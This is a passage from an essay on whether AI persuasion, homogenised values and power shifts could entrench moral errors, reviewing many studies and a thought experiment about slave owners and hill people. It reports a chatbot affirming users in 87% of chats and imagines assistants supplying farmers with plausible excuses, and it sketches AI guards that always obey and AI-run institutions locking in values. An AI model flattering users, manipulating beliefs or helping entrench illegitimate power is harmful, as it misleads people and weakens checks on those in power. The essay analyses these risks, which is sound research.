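Warning people about the bias did not reduce this effect. Yet Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning roughly halved the effect of persuasive chatbots on 3,208 Americans. They caution that their warning might work differently for factual beliefs, which they did not test. Warnings have helped with a factual task, however. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that stressing the risk of error made people less likely to follow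 incorrect suggestions about medical cases. Perhaps warnings fail with autocomplete because most people never notice that the suggestions favor one side.

### When nobody tells the model to persuade

In most of these experiments, the researchers made the AI system take a side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) instead told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people think through a dilemma without recommending anything. Their 200 American participants then wrote advice for the person facing the dilemma and filled in a standard questionnaire about values. Those who chatted with an AI gave more priority to personal goals such as achievement, relative to tradition and concern for others, than those who only read a fixed AI-written list of considerations (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). All three companies' models shifted participants' values in nearly the same direction. The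 difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won, after talking to ChatGPT, talking to another participant or getting no advice. They rated ChatGPT as far more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. But they pledged £25.80 on average after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

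ChatGPT had little effect partly because it adapted to whoever it was advising. When the researchers asked the model to make the choice itself, it gave away the full £97 in all 20 trials. In conversation, when it named a sum, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It also affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser like this will not appear to shift anyone's values, but it could still help to entrench them by repeatedly telling people that what they already wanted to do is fine.

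### How long the changes last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. The table compares the result with other follow-ups, including the one-month follow-up in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of British political opinions.

| Study | What changed | Time since the chat | Share of the effect left |
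| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | Priorities among values | One task later | Almost none |
| Teng and colleagues | How immoral an act seems | About two weeks | All |
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral principles | Two weeks | 59–74% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Opinions on policy | One month | 36–42% |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | Two months | Nearly all |
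| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions on policy | 5–10 months | 14% |

These studies do not suggest that changes in values outlast changes in factual belief. If anything, the conspiracy believers held on to their new opinions best, although the studies differ too much to rank fairly. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that an effect on behaviour faded. When their AI system asked people to donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children, it raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, but four and a half months later they detected no effect on a new donation.

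Conspiracy theories are also an odd choice to represent facts in this comparison, because daily life hardly ever tests them. If a chatbot persuades someone that the moon landings were real, nothing in their daily work or chores will test that belief, so it may last for the same reason that an untested value does.

### Convictions that resist

Psychologists say that people hold an attitude with moral conviction when they see it as a matter of right and wrong rather than of taste or custom. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* describes research in which strong moral convictions were surprisingly resistant to social influence. People tend to feel that they would no longer be themselves without their moral beliefs. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* links moral convictions to an unwillingness to compromise and discusses why people avoid information that might challenge their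 convictions.

The evidence is mixed. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* concludes that people conform less when moral norms are at stake, but it also cites an experiment in which participants followed the majority on moral dilemmas. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, a robot's moral advice influenced participants as much as a human's did, but participants often moved back towards their original choice after hearing different advice.

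These findings are compatible with the trolley experiments if few people have convictions about trolley problems. Researchers choose dilemmas because they are hard, so participants are often torn before the chatbot says anything. A chatbot that can change someone's verdict on the footbridge case might not change their opinion of slavery.

This resistance protects bad convictions, such as those of slave owners, as well as good ones. It also suggests that AI systems might have the most influence on moral questions that are new or that people have never thought much about. Children may be especially open to influence because they have fewer settled convictions.

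### A hundred simulated people

Experiments on individuals leave out the feedback loop in which models also learn from the people they influence. Qiu and colleagues, who proved that such a loop can lock in a false belief, also simulated one. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from an online debate forum. The four topics included whether population decline will be good for young people and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring sooner. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. On all four topics, opinion ended up concentrated near one end of the scale.

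The simulated people were told how far to trust the authority, and they never met new evidence. Language models may also be poor stand-ins for a population. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports that few model-played characters changed their values much over repeated conversations (1.9% with GPT-4o, by a strict measure), yet the spread of values across the simulated population still became distorted. Some of the narrowing that Qiu and colleagues saw could likewise come from how GPT-4.1-Nano plays people. Their topics all combine facts with values, so we cannot use the simulation to compare the two.

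### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues' analysis of WildChat does allow a comparison. WildChat is a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. The researchers extracted more than five million concepts from it and grouped them into a tree of increasingly broad clusters. They then used a language model to pick out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

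To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts at random from what users had written and found the smallest cluster containing both. Let *M* be the size of the whole tree, and *R* the average of *M* divided by the size of that cluster. Diversity is then

1 − log *R* / log *M*

If no pair shares a cluster smaller than the whole tree, *R* is 1 and diversity is 1. If everybody mentions the same concept, *R* equals *M* and diversity is 0. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity would be 0.5 if the smallest cluster shared by each pair contained a thousand concepts.

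The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The diversity of all concepts fell in both groups. If AI mediation narrowed values in particular, the diversity of value-laden concepts should have fallen in both groups, and by more than the diversity of all concepts.

Such trends can have many causes, including changes in who was using the site. Qiu and colleagues therefore also used a regression kink design, which assumes that most other influences change gradually. If the trend in diversity bends sharply on the day the site switches to a new version of a model, the switch is a likely cause. The trend in the diversity of value-laden concepts bent downwards at all three switches they could study. But at both of the GPT-3.5 switches, the trend for all concepts bent downwards too. When they followed the most active 1% of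 users individually, all six of their measures fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. They are not certain why diversity dropped, and they say other events could have coincided with the switches to new versions. Even if the new versions caused the drops, they differed from the old ones in more than what they had learned from users. The measure also tracks what people write about rather than what they think, so two people who ask about slavery count as similar even if one of them is defending it.

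### One moral voice or several

If every model gave the same moral advice, people who used to hear many views might hear only one. Models do give similar answers to direct questions. In 2023 Scherrer and colleagues put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 language models. Most models were uncertain about the hard cases, but several commercial ones had clear preferences and tended to agree. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) asked GPT-3.5 the same questions many times, and its answers barely varied on some questions that divide people, including questions of moral philosophy.

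The model that gave away £97 in every trial was similarly uniform, but the sums it suggested in conversation varied about as much as the human advisers' did, because it was responding to different people. Rahman and colleagues also found that chatting with AI moved people in a common direction without making their values or their advice detectably more alike. Models' advice is therefore probably less uniform in practice than their answers to isolated questions suggest.

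*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the AI system Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If companies train their models on feedback from their own users, this sorting could pull the models in different political directions.

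Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. They then asked both models 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The paired models disagreed on 12% to 41% of the questions, depending on the type of model, and the disagreements followed party lines on average in every run.

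The 90% audiences are a deliberate exaggeration, and two types of model disagreed on less than 4% of questions after gentler training. Companies could also prevent most of the divergence by pooling feedback from both parties, which cut disagreement from 32% to 4% in a test with a smaller model. Divergence would at least make it harder for one set of values to take over everywhere. But each party might become entrenched in its own values, with a model that has learned to agree with it.

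### The missing trial

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, point out that research on AI advice lacks studies that follow large populations over long periods. To compare factual beliefs with values, such a study would also have to let reality test some beliefs and leave others untested.

Researchers could give several thousand people an assistant for a year and have it lean slightly towards one answer on some harmless questions. Some questions would be about facts that people act on, such as how often to water tomatoes. Others would be about facts that never matter in practice, such as which of two ancient cities was larger. The rest would be about values, such as whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died. The researchers would match the three kinds of question for how sure people were at the start and how much they cared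 about the answer, and would compare these people with a group whose assistant did not lean.

Suppose an AI assistant shifted people's beliefs about tomatoes, ancient cities and promises, and only the beliefs about tomatoes recovered. That would suggest that values are easy to entrench because nothing tests them, and that untested facts are just as vulnerable. If only the beliefs about promises stayed shifted, values would be vulnerable for some reason beyond the lack of testing. If people kept overwatering their tomatoes all year because the assistant told them to, testing against reality would protect beliefs much less than the contrast between facts and values implies.

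## Does AI weaken the old checks on moral error or add new ones?

AI could help bad values last by removing what used to disturb them, even if no AI assistant ever changed anyone's mind about right and wrong. A slave revolt, the example of foreigners who lived differently, or the death of a ruler could make a society reconsider its values. But AI might also disturb bad values in new ways, because people can use it to look for mistakes in their own beliefs.

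### When refusal costs nothing

The owners in the imaginary society need the hill people. If the hill people stop work, the barley rots in the fields. The owners also need guards, and some of the guards may have cousins in the hills.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that needs like these may protect ordinary people even more than elections do. Governments have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue have less reason to do so, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AI did most of the work, any government could live on AI profits in much the same way.

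AI could also make force more dependable. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 guards and needs 800 of them to put down a revolt. If 201 refuse to shoot, the revolt succeeds, so the ruler has to avoid orders that many guards would find shocking. Machine guards that always obey would remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they begin. In Railton's account, societies learn from unrest only if repression weakens at some point or the oppressed group gains resources, and it is possible that neither would happen.

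Machines could refuse too. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But soldiers often refuse because they come from the population they are ordered to shoot at. An AI system's refusals depend on its training, so if its developers share the owners' opinion of the hill people, it probably won't refuse to guard the hills.

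Owners with harvesting machines would have no economic reason to enslave anybody, so slavery might end sooner. But the belief that the hill people don't matter could easily outlast slavery, and the owners might then want the hills for power stations. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people struggle to afford land and energy because AI systems can put both to more profitable use. Paying everyone an income out of AI profits would help, but it would make citizens depend on the government without making the government depend on them.

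All this requires AI to replace most human labour, but workers' share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. People might also keep their bargaining power until automation is well advanced, since a strike can still ruin a country whose machines do only half the work.

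### The next valley

Societies have also learned from seeing other people live differently. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. The owners might likewise lose faith in their own system if they saw a free and well-fed village in the next valley.

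If both valleys ask the same assistant how to raise children and settle quarrels, they may come to live alike. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of tests on language models, describes studies in which models reproduced the dominant norms of their training text, with a Western slant. But an assistant can also tell someone who has never left home how people live in a hundred other countries, probably more accurately than a traveller would. AI might therefore reduce the variety of ways of life while making it easier to learn about those that remain.

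AI systems may not all push moral beliefs in the same direction. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models from most major developers a questionnaire about moral concerns such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. The models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. This variation offers some protection against uniformity, though a handful of models could still provide much less variety than thousands of local traditions.

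Developers could try to preserve a variety of views by fitting each assistant to its user, but Qiu and colleagues argue in their work on lock-in that this would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. A user whose assistant had learned his opinions would hear them repeated, even if another user's assistant would have told him something else.

Competition between societies may also weaken as a check on moral error. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an ideology has always needed living people to hold it, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that can repeat and spread an ideology by themselves would remove this limit. Losing this check may matter little for most moral errors, since this kind of selection took centuries at best and often favoured conquerors.

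### Values that don't die with their owners

When rulers die, their successors often want different things. Caplan considers succession the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman counter with an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Even so, they argue that AI able to do any human job could let an institution pursue the same values for millions of years.

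1. The founders store their values in an AI system, discussing hard cases with it until it can predict what they would say about new ones. A written scripture can't do this, because its authors are no longer there to ask.
2. The institution keeps many copies in different places and compares them. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, a majority of three is corrupt about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.
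3. When a difficult question arises, the institution starts up fresh copies that have had no chance to drift. It gives them the relevant facts in different orders, lets them discuss the matter and takes the majority view.
4. Other AI systems carry out the decisions. Supervisors test them and often reset them to an earlier state.

New arguments might still change the copies' minds, but a cautious institution could avoid hearing them and stop everyone else from investigating the same ideas. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that even incoherent values might survive if nobody made philosophical progress.

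As in the earlier opinion model, the answer *m* is fixed, but now somebody has a reason to keep it fixed. The institution's systems need to keep learning facts to act competently, so it would want to correct false beliefs about fertiliser while protecting its value judgments about the hill people. An institution with no rivals could freeze its factual beliefs too, but this might eventually harm it, for example by leaving it unable to escape a dying planet.

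The argument holds only if developers have learned how to give AI systems the goals they intend and the institution has uncontested military and economic power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more certain that information could survive than that anyone could eliminate every source of drift. They claim that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want to bind themselves to values they couldn't later change.

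Some people might reasonably want a little of this stability. For example, an institution could protect basic rights, or resist every source of change except voting and moral reflection. It could also become stable gradually, starting with arrangements meant to last a few decades. That makes lock-in easier to begin, because nobody has to decide at the start which values to keep forever.

### Who would hear a digital mind?

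Resetting and testing AI systems in this way might itself be a moral error. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that doing the same to human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems could also be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Dale and Saad (2024) add in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that merely giving AI systems our values might wrong them, if we owe them some say in what they value.

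The hill people can explain what slavery does to them, even if the owners won't listen. A chatbot's testimony is much harder to use. It learned to talk about pain from people who feel pain, so it might complain without feeling anything. Its developer could also train it to deny having feelings, whether or not it has any.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that AI systems cannot suffer. If that is right, they have no suffering to testify about, so no testimony is missing. But if developers train the systems to accept this conclusion, the systems' agreement will not be evidence for it.

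Researchers could instead study what AI systems do, much as they test how much a hen wants something by measuring how heavy a door she will push to reach it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave it choices between tasks and found that it tended to avoid harmful ones. But training also teaches models to avoid harmful tasks, so the choices may reveal nothing about welfare. Researchers could look inside the system to avoid relying on its words, but they would still need a theory of which internal processes matter. Because software is easy to copy, a mistake about one digital mind could also quickly apply to millions of copies.

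### Checking facts and finding contradictions

Much of the case for slavery relied on false factual claims, and AI could make such claims easier to refute. A computer could now spot in seconds the impossible entries that Edward Jarvis found by hand in the 1840 census. People sometimes change their minds when AI corrects them, as the conspiracy believers did. But Calhoun kept citing the census after Jarvis exposed its errors.

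AI could also search for contradictions on a scale no person could manage. It might read every judgment by a country's courts and list pairs of similar cases that ended differently. Or it might show a voter that her reasons for opposing one policy apply equally to another she supports.

Some models are inconsistent. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three models to reason from a single moral theory about a scenario. They varied the question three times, translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. Depending on the theory and the scenario, up to 78% of these comparisons showed a contradiction. But the models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences may have been reasonable. An inconsistent model can also still find contradictions in other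 people's views.

A bigger danger is that AI will help people hide their contradictions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models tailored their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. It also cites evidence that people rate models' moral advice at least as highly as advice from professional ethicists. A slave owner who asked why it is wrong to enslave his cousin but acceptable to enslave a man from the hills could get a justification that suits him and that he finds convincing.

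### A conversation with 1930

People can now question an AI system trained only on old writing. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 British and American participants to talk to either GPT-5.5 or Talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1930. Participants also predicted how their model would judge four practices, including spanking children and interracial marriage.

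Before the conversations, participants on average thought that morality had declined over the past century. They rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people value being kind, honest and good today and how much people did a century ago. Among those who talked to the 1930 model, the average difference (today's rating minus the rating for a century ago) rose from −0.80 to 0.07, so the perceived decline disappeared. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5, it hardly changed, from −0.61 to −0.54. Those who talked to the 1930 model also reported more reflection, at 4.15 out of 7 compared with 3.43.

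This shows that a conversation that presents an unfamiliar moral outlook can lower people's opinion of past generations. It is weaker evidence that such conversations correct present errors, because participants' ratings of people today didn't change. The researchers measured the effect straight after the conversation, and they deliberately chose contested practices, on most of which the two models disagreed.

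AI could similarly represent others who are absent, such as future generations or the hill people, but only from the records it has. The blog post *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when somebody asked 70 copies of Talkie who they were, most of the answers described men, often Londoners, with occupations such as physician and journalist. A model trained only on the owners' books might represent the hill people, but only as the owners imagined them.

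Attempts to model new institutions would face the same difficulty. Suppose the owners simulate emancipation before trying it. If their books portray freed people as dangerous, as Condorcet feared, the simulated freed people may riot and the owners may cancel the real experiment. Yakura and colleagues identify a related problem in their proposal to train two models forward from 1930, one of them on a history without the Second World War. No one could check that model's output, because no record of such a history exists.

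### Where a belief came from

Another way to challenge a belief is to show that it has a suspicious origin. In an example Dale and Saad adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Philosophers call this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater, because it removes your good reason for holding the belief without showing that the belief is false.

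Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the claim that natural selection shaped our values, favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally right. Local versions target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species, while global versions target all moral values.

AI could apply the same reasoning to more recent origins. For example, it might trace the belief that the hill people feel little pain back through old schoolbooks to a slave trader's pamphlet. This would be especially useful against the errors Buchanan describes, which children learn from people they trust. Someone who learned that all their evidence came from one self-interested source would have good reason to look for better evidence.

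Still, we can learn that a belief is unsupported without learning what to believe instead. Dale and Saad consider an ambitious debunking argument that our values are so badly mistaken that we can't guess the right ones. If we responded by telling AI to follow whatever moral theory is true, we would be relying on our own values to choose that instruction, so the argument would cast doubt on it too. They think global arguments like this one are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up so many beliefs.

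Debunking arguments that target only some values leave others that people can use to correct their mistakes, but people can choose which values to target. Some philosophers argue that evolutionary explanations discredit selfish values but not impartial benevolence. An AI system's owner might ask it to debunk sympathy for strangers instead, and it could probably produce a persuasive argument.

### Learning from nine centuries

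A more ambitious idea is to teach AI how moral views improve. Tianyi Qiu, who later led the work on lock-in, made an early attempt with Zhang and colleagues in *ProgressGym* (2024), a set of tools. They collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and used them to train two models for each of nine centuries. Each model stood in for people of its time, and the researchers summarised its values as 19 numbers.

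They then set an AI system three tasks: to keep up with values as they changed from century to century, to predict later values from earlier ones, and to interact with the simulated people without holding back their moral development. Some methods retrained the system on each century's preferences. Others extended the trend to anticipate later preferences, so if support for a practice had fallen from 80% to 60%, they might use 40% as the target.

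Extending the trend did not consistently beat plain retraining. On the prediction task, when both used a reward model, the best trend-extending method scored 29.5 and plain retraining scored 23.3. With a training technique that needs no reward model, the scores were 30.1 and 31.7. The researchers called the results exploratory and said their simulated people reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. One likely reason is that they built the historical models from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text.

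A more basic problem is that the prediction task rewards a system for being close to later values, so whatever came later counts as progress. A system scored this way in the 1790s would have scored higher for predicting that Napoleon would restore slavery in Guadeloupe.

Qiu's next project studied how lock-in might happen instead of how to prevent it. The 2026 survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* places ProgressGym in a growing body of work on systems that adjust as people's norms change. Other researchers, including Talkie's developers, have built historical models from scratch, which avoids contamination from modern text.

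### A critic raised by the owners

The main objection to all these checks is that an AI system learns its standards from the society it is supposed to correct. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", a small model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. A larger one imitated a demographic report. It invented a figure of 700,000 foreign Jews, but three lines away it put the total for the whole province at 82,000. In the time-machine experiment, Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve practices, and if Talkie's answers reflect the prejudices of 1930, GPT-5.5's may well reflect present-day prejudices.

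The objection is strongest where AI has to decide which values are mistaken or whose interests count. It is weaker where AI checks factual claims. Recognizing that 700,000 is more than 82,000 doesn't require good values, so AI can expose some false claims that support a prejudice even if it shares the prejudice.

Separately trained systems might converge on the same moral views, and their agreement would be good evidence for those views if their errors were independent. Suppose each of five systems has a 30% chance of endorsing some moral error. If the chances are independent, all five will endorse it only about one time in 400, but if they all learned morality from the same books, that might rise to 30% of the time. Today's developers use much of the same text, and Kirgis found that their models diverge anyway.

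It would be more impressive if AI systems trained on very different records came closer to agreeing as they reflected. If a system trained only on slave owners' books came to oppose slavery, its training text alone would not easily explain the change. But even very different human records share some gaps, because animals such as hens can't contribute to them.

The other reply is that finding a contradiction requires no agreed moral standard. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tests a method that relies on coherence instead of human verdicts. The method starts with a few random verdicts and repeatedly adds or changes one. It tends to keep changes that remove contradictions and make the verdicts easier for a language model to predict from one another.

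The resulting verdicts matched people's at least 81% of the time on a set of everyday moral judgments. Another test used 8,094 statements, each pairing one of 38 human rights with one of 213 groups of people. The method wrongly rejected 4.1% of them, compared with 9.85% for ordinary chat models. Some of the statements were about whether a group *has* a right, not whether it should have one, so a few of the rejections counted as errors may have accurately described discrimination.

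Coherence probably helps because a model that grants a right to most groups will rate denying it to one as unlikely. But in the owners' society, "everyone except the hill people" might be just as predictable as "everyone". Alizadeh and colleagues measured success against human judgments and a human declaration of rights, so their results show that coherence can recover widely held values, but not that it can correct them.

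A better use of consistency is to test the reasons people give. A slave owner might say that enslaving the hill people is permissible because they can't read. An AI system could point out that his youngest daughter can't read either. He might answer that she will learn, and the system could reply that the hill children would also learn if somebody taught them. The system can do this without judging whether slavery is wrong, because the owner supplies the standard and the system only applies it to new cases.

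He can always escape by saying that hill people are different and refusing to say how. This would at least show him, and anyone listening, that he had run out of reasons. The reply therefore partly answers the objection, but it relies on an AI system that keeps asking awkward questions and an owner who keeps answering them. A system trained to please customers may not ask such questions, and many owners would switch to another assistant if theirs did.

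### Excuses for dead barley

The same skill at producing reasons could protect factual errors. When Lysenko's farming methods failed, he had to blame enemies, and Stalin's secret police had to frighten people who knew better. An AI system could instead give each farmer a plausible excuse for the failure that fit the conditions on his farm.

Suppose a farmer is 99% sure that salt helps barley. He thinks a crop fails 10% of the time if salt helps and 90% of the time if it doesn't. Three failures in a row should then reduce his confidence to about 12%. Now suppose that after each failure his assistant persuades him that bad weather gave even a well-fertilised crop a 60% chance of failing. After three failures he is still about 97% sure, because he now treats the same failures as much weaker evidence against salt.

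This would make factual errors harder to correct, which would narrow the contrast between facts and values. The lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues also narrows it, since its people keep measuring the truth and still end up believing something false. But excuses about the weather are factual claims that a rain gauge can refute. An assistant with good weather records could also help the farmer separate the effect of salt from that of drought, much as laboratory results helped the Tanzanian farmers judge their fertiliser. Whether AI protects or exposes a factual error depends partly on whether it has such records and uses them honestly.

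Whether people correct an error also depends on how much it hurts them. Poor farmers can't accept excuses for a bad harvest for long, because they run out of food. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that a society with advanced AI could be extremely rich, and a rich society can survive a great many mistakes. It could keep salting one valley's barley for centuries, eat the harvest from the others, and have little reason to investigate the soil.
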